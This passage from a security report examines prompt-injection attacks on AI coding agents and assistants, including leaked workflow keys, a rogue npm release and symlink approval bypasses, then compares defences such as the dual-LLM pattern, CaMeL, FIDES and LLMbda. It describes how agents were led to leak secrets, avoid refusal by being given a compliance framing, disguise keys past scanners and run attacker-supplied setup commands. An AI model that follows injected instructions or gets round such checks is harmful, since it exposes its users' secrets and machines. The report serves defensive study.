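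Microsoft's researchers tested this in a lab with text like that an outsider could put in an issue. They presented the task as a compliance review and had Claude alter the key slightly before printing it. This kept the model from refusing and got the key past GitHub's scanner, which looks for known key formats. Both tool calls and the disguise depended on model output. An attacker could then have collected the key from a web request, a comment or a public log, depending on how the project had set up the workflow.

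Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the read tool from several of these special files. The fix is a blocklist, so it protects only the files on the list.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes an error in how the action checked who could trigger it. The action normally ran only for people who could change the project, but it also accepted any *GitHub App*, an automated account. Anyone can create such an app and have it open an issue on a public project. RyotaK's test issue led Claude to read the workflow's keys and write them into the issue, where an attacker could collect them and use them to gain permission to change the project's code.

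Anthropic used a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it. Anthropic fixed the trust check on 16 January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported the flaw.

RyotaK also found that two workflows could combine into a longer chain. Anthropic's example triage workflow let anyone trigger Claude and gave it permission to edit issues. An attacker could steal that permission, wait for a trusted person to ask Claude for help, and change that person's issue before Claude read it. A second, more powerful workflow would then treat the attacker's text as the trusted person's. Anthropic now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow starts.

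Claude also used a GitHub command to view issues by number, but the command accepted web addresses too, and an address could carry a stolen key to an attacker's server. Anthropic fixed this by wrapping the command so that it accepts only a number. RyotaK still advises against letting strangers trigger the action, and he reports finding around 50 ways past Claude Code's permission system.

Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public projects. In one, an issue on a copy of a large documentation project asked for "diagnostic telemetry". The project's agent made tool calls in the order the issue specified, finding the right page, adding a hidden script to it, and proposing the change to the maintainers. If someone had accepted the change and published the page, visitors' browsers could have sent their login tokens to the attacker. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using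 the copy to test which texts worked, and reports no victims.

For such workflows, Microsoft recommends the *Agents Rule of Two*, which allows an agent at most two of the following: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The third condition is broader than the lethal trifecta's because it includes changes as well as leaks.

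The rule can fail to prevent an attack if developers overlook a sensitive system. Suppose Cline's maintainers had removed every secret from the triage workflow but left the shell. The agent would have appeared to have only untrusted input and the ability to change things, a combination the rule allows. The attacker could still have altered the shared cache and taken the publishing tokens from the nightly workflow. The rule would have prohibited this setup only if the maintainers had counted the cache as a sensitive system.

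### The 0DIN demonstration: setup instructions that fetched a command

Coding agents on developers' own machines can often reach more than a triage agent can, including source code, cloud accounts and login keys. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, showed how a stranger's project could reach all of these. Their paper, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describes a developer who downloads the project and asks Claude Code to get it running.

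The project's instructions looked normal. Claude installed the required packages and tried to start the program, which stopped with an error message naming a setup command. Claude ran that command. The setup script looked up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of website names, and ran its contents as a command. The researchers controlled the record, and the command gave them remote access with the developer's own permissions. The developer saw only a message that the environment was ready.

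Claude's output triggered the package installation and the setup command, and ordinary code carried out the later steps. The injected text contained nothing strange, since programs often tell their users to run a setup command. Khan's issue title and RyotaK's test issue also imitated error messages. An agent that fixes errors without asking is useful, but an attacker can exploit this behavior by writing a fake error message.

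The repository contained a script that ran whatever a stranger's server supplied, and a careful reviewer could have objected to that. Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository contained no malicious code, and Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats the claim, but it is true only of the final command, which was stored elsewhere. The agent made the attack easier by running the script without anyone reading it, though a developer who followed the instructions by hand would have had the same result.

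The researchers recommend that agents show developers what a command will do, including the contents of any script it runs and anything that script downloads. This would help, but the attacker can change the record after the agent has displayed it, so the agent would have to save the displayed text and run exactly that text. A developer who opens unfamiliar projects in a container with no keys and little network access doesn't have to rely on reading the script correctly.

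Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate and report no victims. They also mention no fix by Anthropic.

### Copilot Chat: two readings of one edit

VS Code had added a confirmation for edits to sensitive files. *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, by the researcher ahacker1, describes how the security company Hacktron found a way past it through a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat.

Copilot's editing tool accepts a *patch*, a text that describes changes to files, including moves to a new path. The code that decided whether to ask the user for approval checked only the file's original path, while the code that made the edit used the new one. A patch could therefore appear to change a harmless text file but write to Git's settings, which can include a command for Git to run.

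In the demonstration, a public issue contained the hostile instructions. A maintainer clicked a button to have Copilot work on the issue. This opened a cloud development environment and sent the issue's text to the model. The model wrote one patch that changed Git's settings and another that turned on automatic updates from the project's server. The second change could require the user's approval, but ahacker1 expected most people to accept it because it looked harmless. At the next update, Git ran the attacker's command and sent out the maintainer's GitHub token.

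The attack needed model output for the two patches, and it worked only with certain models. GPT-4.1 was the most convenient. Claude models could not use this editing tool, so the attack did not work on them, but this does not show how well they would resist the instructions. The version that started from an issue also worked only against users without a paid Copilot licence.

ahacker1 calls this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw, a term for cases in which something changes between a check and the action it was meant to approve. Here, nothing had to change. Two pieces of code read the same patch differently. To prevent this, the program should work out the final path once, check that path, and pass the same result to the code that writes the file. The write-up describes a demonstration, with no victims and no date for a fix.

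### Where the chains could have been cut

| Case | What entered | Borrowed privilege | Where to cut the chain | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | The employee's access to company data | Keep outside email out of the prompt, or block outside images and links in replies | Microsoft fixed its servers |
| Cline | Probably an issue title | The release workflow's publishing tokens | Remove the shell tool, or separate the caches | Cline removed the triage agent and its long-lived npm tokens |
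| Claude Code Action, Microsoft's test | Text of the kind found in issues | The agent process's access to keys | Run the reading tool in the sandbox, or keep keys out of its process | Anthropic blocked the files that expose keys |
| 0DIN | Setup instructions and an error message | The developer's account | Use a container without keys | The researchers report no fix |
| Copilot Chat | An issue | The maintainer's GitHub token | Check the path that the tool will write to | ahacker1 reports no fix |

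In most of these cases, a safeguard blocked one route of attack but not another. Microsoft's filter recognised one notation for images but not the other. Claude's shell ran in a sandbox, but its reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could reach the same keys. Copilot Chat checked where a file came from and then wrote it somewhere else. Cline had a secure way to publish, but an old token still allowed publishing without it.

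A check is more reliable at the sink, where all the routes meet. This is the final path for a file edit and the outgoing request for a leak. Once the attacker had the token, Cline's maintainers controlled no such point, because npm would accept a release from anyone who held it, so their best chance was to stop the agent before then.

Breaking an attack chain also limits some products more than others. Cline lost little by removing shell access from a program that sorted bug reports. Copilot becomes less useful if it can't read email from outside the company, and a coding agent that can't run setup commands can't do much of what developers want from it. In those cases it makes more sense to limit what the agent can reach or send.

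### Confirmed harm

Of these cases, only Cline's led to confirmed harm outside a test. Someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised release, which was downloaded about 4,000 times and installed OpenClaw on an unknown number of machines. No public account reports stolen user data. Prompt injection probably led to the harm through a model's output, but this has not been proven.

RyotaK warns that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations he found. The only such attack in his timeline is the one on Cline, so his warning should not count as a second incident. A separate campaign in February 2026 attacked six open-source projects. According to Eilon Cohen (2026), the attackers also published a malicious editor extension designed to start AI coding agents on victims' machines.

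The real total could be higher. An EchoLeak attack would have looked like a broken image to the employee, and ShadowLeak could have left no trace on the employer's network. StepSecurity noticed the Cline release because npm makes every new version public. A company whose assistant leaks one document has no comparable public record to check and may never suspect a leak.

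## Whether the fault lies in the model or in the program

In the attack on Cline, a model probably followed a stranger's instructions, and Cline's maintainers had given it a shell in which it could run them. One could blame the model for following the instructions or the maintainers for what the instructions could do. The answer affects whether the company that trains the model or the developers who build on it must fix the problem.

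### Four weaknesses

The usual names for these faults come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes a ranked list of risks in applications built on language models.

Prompt injection concerns the text that enters the model. In EchoLeak, for example, an outsider's email led Copilot to write company data into an image address. OWASP's current definition, as given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is wider than the one used here. It covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even input from a legitimate user.

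OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the problem as a program's failure to check and clean a model's output sufficiently before passing it to other components. GCVE's *CWE-1426* records an example in the workplace chat program Mattermost. Its AI plugin did not restrict which domains the model could make it contact, so a prompt injection could extract data from servers the victim could access.

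*Excessive agency* means the application gives the model more functions, wider permissions or more freedom to act unsupervised than the job needs. Cline's triage agent only had to read and label issues, but it could run any command. Checking the format of its commands would not have helped, because a shell tool is supposed to accept any command.

*Overreliance* means trusting output that is wrong. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer's assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The case involves no attacker, and the report is safe to display and store.

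These categories overlap. OWASP's entry on output handling lists invented package names among its scenarios, although the main problem in that scenario is that the model's answer is false.

### OWASP's 2026 revision

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August 2026. Using the comparison of editions by Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, the four weaknesses have ranked as follows:

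| Weakness | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Overreliance, called misinformation since 2025 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The new name, "misinformation", emphasizes the output rather than the user's trust in it. The 2026 definition also covers false output that influences a program or another agent, so the output can do harm even if no person reads it.

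Improper output handling fell to last place even though its definition grew. It now includes terminals that interpret control characters in the output and programs that automatically load outside images or links, as in the EchoLeak attack. Software developer Advait Patel says in a ReversingLabs article that the category fell because the risks above it became more urgent, not because output handling became safe.

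OWASP checked its members' votes against recorded incidents for the first time. It collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. The votes count for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": teams work so hard against injection that few successful attacks reach a public database.

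That explanation is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it. The way analysts classify flaws could also lower the count. *CWE-1426*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software flaw types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes a product that uses a generative model without adequately checking its output. MITRE discourages analysts from assigning this entry to real vulnerabilities. It tells them to look for the root cause and suggests code injection, for example, when a program passes the output to something that runs code. GCVE lists only three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426. An analyst following MITRE's advice would classify Semantic Kernel's search-term flaw as code injection, and a count by category might then not show that the attack started with a prompt.

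### The argument for distrusting all output

The case for holding the program responsible has three premises:

1. Untrusted text in a prompt can influence the model's output.
2. No model reliably prevents this.
3. A program must not give authority to untrusted values.

The program must therefore treat every value the model can influence as if an attacker had chosen it.

The first premise is hard to deny, because a support assistant has to respond to what customers write. The third premise is an ordinary security rule. A value has authority if the program uses it to justify something that its source had no right to do. For example, a program can use an order number typed by a customer to select one of her own orders, but should not treat it as permission to show her someone else's.

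The conclusion covers only prompts that contain untrusted text. The argument doesn't apply to a nightly report that the shop runs from figures no outsider can alter, though the model could still make a mistake or have been poisoned in training.

OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user. This advice is sound as long as they choose the right user's level of trust. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email deserves no more trust than the stranger, even if it is working for the company's director.

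### Evidence that no model is reliable

The second premise is the one that better models could overturn, but none has yet. Attackers in Gray Swan's 2025 competition beat all 13 models at least some of the time. Dziemian and colleagues also found strategies that worked across many tasks and several model families. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

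Even against Claude Opus 5, the most resistant model in a comparison on Schneier on Security, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts in 2.0% of cases. The rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5, also made by Anthropic. It was 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, two less capable variants of GPT-5.6.

A newer or more capable model isn't always safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano. *INFUSE* also cautions that Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate of 3.2% should not be read as resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

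OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Schneier on Security calls prevention impossible in the general case. The argument here depends only on the weaker point that nobody has yet built a model that attackers can't mislead, and AI companies still act on that basis. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bounty, which several of them are sponsoring, for injections against agents in real products.

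### Would a safe agent be useless?

One objection is that an agent can't do any work if it isn't allowed to act on anything it reads. People use agents so that they don't have to read everything themselves.

A program can still act on a value that it treats as attacker-controlled. Websites accept text from strangers and act on it, but only within the sender's rights. David C reports a similar rule for models, which came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant that reads email from the public would then have only the tools that the public may use.

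This rule is too strict for the shop if its developers apply it literally. The prompt about order 4417 contains text from the customer, the courier and perhaps a seller. If all three limits apply, the assistant may do only what each of them may do:

allowed actions = customer's rights ∩ courier's rights ∩ seller's rights

The customer may claim a refund for a lost parcel, but the courier and the seller may not claim one for her, so the assistant couldn't issue the refund she is owed.

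The shop can avoid this by authorizing refunds based on the courier's tracking data, which customers and sellers can't edit, instead of the model's output. The model still works out what the customer is complaining about, so the assistant remains useful even though its output can't authorize a refund.

The objection is stronger when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as the steps in a colleague's email or a project's setup instructions. The user can't list the permitted steps beforehand without doing much of the work. Some designs can keep part of this usefulness by separating the reading of outside text from the choice of actions, but a task that requires following outside instructions will always carry some risk. David C advises that an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

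### Do better models solve the problem?

Models clearly differ in how well they resist prompt injection. In the TicketOracle experiment, the same attack on the same application could succeed every time with one model and never with another. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more resistant than its earlier models in every evaluation the company ran. Developers should choose a more resistant model when they can.

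How much this helps depends on what the program lets a successful attack do. Suppose attackers send the shop 10,000 messages that try to trigger an undeserved refund of 60 euros, and the refund code checks nothing. In the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5. If those rates applied here, which is only an illustration, the shop would pay:

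- with GPT-5.6 Sol, 10,000 × 0.031 × 60 = 18,600 euros
- with Opus 5, 10,000 × 0.002 × 60 = 1,200 euros

If the shop lets the assistant refund up to 6,000 euros because the attack success rate is low, the expected loss with Opus 5 rises to 120,000 euros. The better model makes each attack less likely to succeed, but the higher refund limit more than cancels that benefit.

Some of the measured improvement also comes from safeguards added to the model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and in 0.5% with them. A developer who uses the same model without those safeguards can't expect the lower figure. Safeguards helped less when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, where VentureBeat reports that they reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

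Better models matter most where the program has nothing to check, as when a hostile hotel listing changes only the assistant's recommendation. The user can compare other sources, but otherwise she depends on the model to resist the manipulation. Developers can protect actions by treating the model's output as untrusted, but this does much less to protect advice.

### User approval and the symbolic-link dispute

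Many agents ask the user before taking a risky action. If the user agrees, one might say that any harm is the user's responsibility.

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, describes a case that tests this view. It concerns *symbolic links*, entries in a folder that look like files but point to a location elsewhere. A hostile project can include a link with the name of a harmless settings file that points to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can be used to log in to the machine. The project also includes instructions to add a line to the "settings". If the agent follows them, it writes the line to the sensitive file, which may let the attacker log in.

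Wiz found variations of this flaw in six coding assistants:

| Product | What the user saw | Response to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Amazon fixed it |
| Cursor | A proposed edit showing the link's name | Cursor's makers fixed it |
| Google Antigravity | A permission request showing the link's name | Google fixed it |
| Claude Code | A permission request showing the link's name | Anthropic rejected the report |
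| Augment | No request | The makers acknowledged the report, with no fix by publication |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | The makers acknowledged the report, with no fix by publication |

Anthropic replied that the attack was outside its *threat model*, the set of attacks that a product is meant to withstand. The user has to confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts work in it. In Wiz's scenario, the user had done that and then approved the edit. In Anthropic's view, the product left both decisions to the user.

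Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information. The request named a settings file in the project, but the edit would change a different file. In Wiz's test, the real target appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in the request.

Wiz has the better argument about the second decision. A user who agrees to an edit of one file has not agreed to an edit of another, and trusting the folder doesn't authorize the second edit, because the target lies outside that folder. Anthropic is right that a tool can't make every judgement for the user about whether a project is safe, and someone who trusts a hostile project can come to harm in many other ways. But the program can reliably check where a link points without making that kind of judgement, and most users would never think to check.

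The fault here was in the program. The model had produced the relevant fact, but the code that wrote the permission request didn't use it. A more resistant model might have refused the edit, but it could not have corrected the request. The proper fix doesn't depend on the model's reasoning either. Wiz recommends that the program resolve the link before asking, warn the user if the target is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees.

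It is unclear when Claude Code began to warn users before writing to sensitive files through a link. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 give the warning. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that, after an internal review, it had added the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. If so, version 2.1.42 should already have had it. Wiz published Anthropic's statement without explaining the discrepancy. Either way, Anthropic now gives users the information that Wiz said was missing.

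SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so Wiz was praising its owner's response when it listed Google among the companies that fixed the flaw. But Amazon and Cursor's makers reached the same conclusion as Google, and Wiz rated the flaw in Google's product as critical. ITPro reports no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

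User approval can be a defence, but only if the program asks before it acts and accurately describes what it will do. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote their changes before the user could approve them, so the user could only try to undo the damage. Even an accurate request can fail if the user can't judge it or has already approved fifty others that day. Approval works best for a few important actions whose effects are easy to state, such as "Pay 6,000 euros to this account?"

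### The comparison with SQL injection

David C warns against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because the two can't be fixed in the same way. SQL injection can be fixed with parameterised queries, but prompts have no equivalent because the model processes instructions and data in the same way. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection makes the same point.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. Hardy's compiler, for example, could have checked whether the user had permission to change the billing file. But a language model can't reliably distinguish whose request it is following, so David C thinks developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

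The model has a flaw that nobody knows how to remove, but the host program holds the privileges, and it can make the check that Hardy's compiler left out, whatever the model outputs. Whether the flaw gives an attacker access to the shop's orders therefore depends on code that the shop's developers can repair.

The comparison with SQL injection also still holds at the sink. Once the output leaves the model, it often goes to a component that can separate instructions from data:

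| Component that receives the text | Can it keep data apart from instructions? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | Training and markers only make attacks less likely to work |
| Database | Yes | A parameterised query |
| Web browser | Yes | Encoding for the place in the page where the text appears |
| Operating system | Yes | Starting the program directly, with separate arguments |

MITRE observes that many vulnerabilities attributed to prompt injection look like typical injection flaws, except that the dangerous input arrives through the model, and compares them to second-order SQL injection. The old fixes work because a database can handle a value the same way whether a person or a model supplied it.

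OWASP's entry on output handling lists running model-written SQL "without proper parameterization" as a cause of SQL injection. But if the model writes the whole query, parameterization can't stop the query from deleting a table, so developers still need to restrict the database role.

The history of SQL injection gives some reason to act early. David C recalls that researchers first described it in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

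Developers of agent frameworks can already provide safer defaults at the sink, though not at the prompt. LangChain stopped loading secrets from environment variables by default, and Semantic Kernel replaced its list of forbidden operations with lists of permitted ones. Applications that install these updates get these protections even if their developers don't know about the flaws.

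## Designs that keep untrusted text from steering the program

A check at the sink can block a refund, but by then a courier's remark may already have influenced which function the assistant called. Several research groups have designed agents that prevent this. They aim to let untrusted text inform an answer, but not select, parameterise or trigger a privileged action without explicit authority.

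In the shop, a seller's product description may influence what the assistant writes about a kettle, but it must not make the assistant choose the refund function, supply the order number for a refund, or cause a second refund. Authority for these actions must come from someone entitled to give it, such as a developer who decided in advance that the courier's tracking status can justify a refund.

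*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an integrity model that Biba published in 1977. In that model, a program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's level of trust, and a program at a low level may not authorise an action at a higher one. An ordinary agent loop breaks this rule as soon as the first lookup returns, because the prompt that produces the next tool call contains the courier's words.

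### A plan fixed before reading

In the simplest design, the model writes the complete list of tool calls from the user's request, before any outside text enters its prompt. The host program then runs the list as written. The tool filter in AgentDojo fixed only which tools the agent could use, while this list also fixes the order, number and arguments of the calls.

Suppose an employee of the shop asks the assistant to send the courier's record for order 4417 to the returns desk. The plan has two lines:

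```
record = look_up_order(4417)
send_message(to = "returns desk", text = record)
```

The model wrote the name *record* without seeing what the record contains. The host program makes these two calls and sends the message to this recipient no matter what the courier typed. The message may still contain hostile text, which an employee or another assistant at the returns desk will read.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines the tasks for which such a plan is enough. It calls a task *data independent* if the same sequence of calls, ending in the same reply, solves it whatever the stored data are.

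Forwarding the record meets this condition, but deciding on a refund does not. The right sequence includes a payment if the courier lost the parcel but not if it arrived, so something has to read the record before the program can choose the sequence.

### The two-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed having a second model do that reading. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. Ordinary code, which he calls the controller, passes material between them. In the shop, the host program would be the controller.

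If an employee asks for a summary of the latest complaint, the steps are:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest complaint. The host program fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The host program sends the complaint to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the host program to display `$VAR2`. The host program puts the summary on the employee's screen.

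A hostile complaint can make the summary false, but it can't trigger a tool call, and the privileged model never reads the complaint or the summary. Willison makes an exception when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the host program can check that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also depends on the user's own words being safe, so it fails if somebody tricks the user into pasting hostile text. The displayed summary can still contain text meant to deceive the reader, such as a request to copy private data into a website.

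### CaMeL: the request becomes a program

The pattern has another weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out when they introduced CaMeL. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps and has the quarantined model find the address. Hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

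CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values each new value derives from and who may read it. Before a tool call, it checks this record against a policy. For Bob's document, the policy could require a trusted recipient. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter would either refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

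### The refund request in CaMeL

CaMeL trusts whoever types the request. That suits a personal assistant, but the shop can't let a customer's message become the program that decides on her refund. Suppose instead that an employee reads her message and types: "Refund order 4417 if the courier lost the parcel." The privileged model might write this program, shown here in outline:

```
order = look_up_order(4417)

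lost = quarantined_model(
    "Does this remark say that the parcel is lost?",
    order.courier_remark,
    allowed_answers = ["yes", "no"]
)

if lost is "yes":
    issue_refund(order.id, order.amount_paid)
```

The refund then goes through four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the employee's sentence and the tool descriptions. It has seen nothing from the customer, the courier or a seller.
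2. The interpreter runs the lookup. It marks the order number and the amount as the shop's own records, and the remark as the courier's text.
3. The quarantined model reads the remark and answers "yes". The interpreter marks *lost* as derived from the courier's text.
4. The interpreter reaches the refund call and checks the policy, which says that the order number and amount must come from the shop's records or its staff. Both do, so the shop pays 60 euros.

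An instruction in the remark to also refund order 4418 would have no effect, because the program contains no call to refund that order and the quarantined model cannot make one.

The *branch on untrusted data* remains, because a false remark can change the answer to "yes" even when the arguments of the refund call contain no untrusted data. Garby and colleagues describe a rule that blocks a call directly under a condition on secret data. Extending that rule to untrusted data would not help the shop, because the interpreter would block every deserved refund along with this one. The program should test the courier's tracking status instead of the remark.

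A *false value in a permitted slot* can also get through. Suppose the customer's card has expired, so the program asks the quarantined model to find a bank account number in her emails. An attacker who has emailed the shop in her name can supply their own correctly formatted number. CaMeL stops the payment if the shop's policy accepts only accounts that she confirmed while logged in. But if the policy accepts any account number from an email, to save staff time, every check passes and the attacker gets the money, because CaMeL tracks where a value came from but doesn't check whether it is true.

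According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper demonstrates two *side channels*, which are ways to infer hidden data from a program's behavior, and excludes from its scope attacks whose only effect is misleading text. CaMeL is therefore not designed to prevent the attack on a hotel recommendation. Willison quotes the paper's statement that prompt injections are not solved.

### FIDES: labels checked at the sink

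FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the agent loop, so the model still chooses one call at a time. The host program labels everything the model reads. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes FIDES and CaMeL as two implementations of Willison's pattern.

Each label has two parts. The *integrity* part marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a value derived from both is untrusted. The *confidentiality* part lists who may read the data. When the host program combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result:

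readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the shop's staff and the courier may read a customer's address, while the staff and the payment service may read her payment record. Only the staff may then read a text that draws on both.

The host program can apply two policies before each tool call. The first permits a call with consequences, such as a refund, only if trusted data alone produced the call and its arguments. The second permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read that data. An email to the courier that mentions the customer's payment would fail this second check. This policy alone doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits what an injection can leak.

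A plain agent with these policies would soon be stuck, because one courier's remark would make its whole prompt untrusted. FIDES therefore hides such a remark behind a variable name, as in the two-model pattern. CaMeL's privileged model plans without seeing what the tools return, but the FIDES model can see any result that wouldn't lower the trust level of its prompt or narrow the list of people who may read it. In the shop, it would see the order amount and react to it, while the remark would stay hidden.

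The model can open the hidden remark if it has to, but the model's prompt then becomes untrusted, and the host program refuses refunds from that point on. Alternatively, a quarantined model can answer a question about the remark in a fixed format. The answer's label records its type and origin, which allows the optional exception for yes-or-no answers.

Policies can also set different rules for different arguments of the same call. When the agent sends a message, the host program can require a trusted recipient but still allow text from a web search in the body. The agent can then, for example, forward a summary of untrusted material to a manager without letting that material determine who receives it.

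With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through. The checks also interfered less with FIDES's work than with a basic agent's. Under the same kind of enforcement, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

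The formal guarantee covers data that a tool call copies directly. It does not cover implicit flow, so an observer who sees which calls the agent makes may still learn something about a secret. Costa and colleagues judged a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would practically forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything private.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

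Garby and colleagues, who found the gap in CaMeL's labelling, designed LLMbda to provide a guarantee that covers both direct and implicit flow. LLMbda is a *calculus*, a minimal programming language defined by exact rules. Every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. A program can copy a conversation, use the copy and discard it, or clear a conversation and start again. Developers can therefore write the two-model pattern as an ordinary program, with as many separate conversations as they need.

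The central theorem concerns *noninterference*, the requirement that untrusted text not influence results labelled "trusted". It compares two runs of the shop's program that differ only in the courier's remark, which is labelled "untrusted". Because a model's replies are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of the results over all possible replies.

It makes one exception. The remark may affect whether the program finishes, since a failed check halts it. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances that the program doesn't finish with each remark, then

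distance between the two sets of results ≤ (*q*₁ + *q*₂) / 2

where the distance is half the sum of the differences in probability over all results that an observer can tell apart. If the program fails to finish 4% of the time with one remark and 6% with the other, the distance is at most 5%. If it always finishes, the distance is zero.

The theorem holds for every program in the calculus, including agents that write code and run it. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, which verifies each step by machine, and they run their agents on the same interpreter they proved correct.

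The guarantee assumes that developers label each source of data correctly. The theorem that links the interpreter to the mathematics also assumes that the model's replies follow fixed probabilities given the conversation so far. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network. Noninterference holds however the model behaves, even if an attacker influences every reply.

Programs sometimes need to act on an untrusted value, so LLMbda has an instruction that *endorses* a value, relabeling it as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, but it doesn't protect the shop against a wrong refund. If the program endorses the "yes" that came from a courier's remark, a false remark can trigger the payment without violating either theorem. A reviewer can at least find the instruction in the code and ask whether the shop should accept that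 risk.

### The banking test

Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. When the agent's code fails, the error message may contain untrusted text, and a new attempt based on that message would be untrusted too. The agent therefore tries its code first on invented data, where every response is safe to read, and then runs the finished code on the real accounts.

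The researchers ran each of the 16 tasks three times without attacks. They also reran CaMeL on two of the same models:

| Agent | Checks | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | On | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| CaMeL | Off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL | On | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are 19 to 27 percentage points, too wide to show a difference between the LLMbda agent and CaMeL without checks. The drop is much larger with CaMeL's checks on. A plausible cause is that banking tasks often need payment details from a file or a message, and a strict policy blocks their use.

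The LLMbda agent avoids some of these refusals because its model can write endorsements into the code before seeing any outside data. Without this option, MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 tasks instead of 31. The comparison also somewhat favours the LLMbda agent because it implements only some of CaMeL's policies.

Under attack, the LLMbda agent failed in two of 1,296 runs across three models. CaMeL failed in none of the 588 runs scored with its checks on and in five of the 622 scored with them off. In this test, keeping the planning model away from untrusted text stopped most attacks. The checks stopped a few more but had a large downside. They are still worth keeping because Costa and colleagues found that practical attacks succeed without them.

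### Context-to-Execution Integrity: permission for the call itself

A refund can have the right order number and the right amount and still be wrong, because the shop has already paid it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, a single-author preprint, therefore requires three separate kinds of authority before a tool runs:

| Authority for | Question | In the shop |
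|---|---|---|
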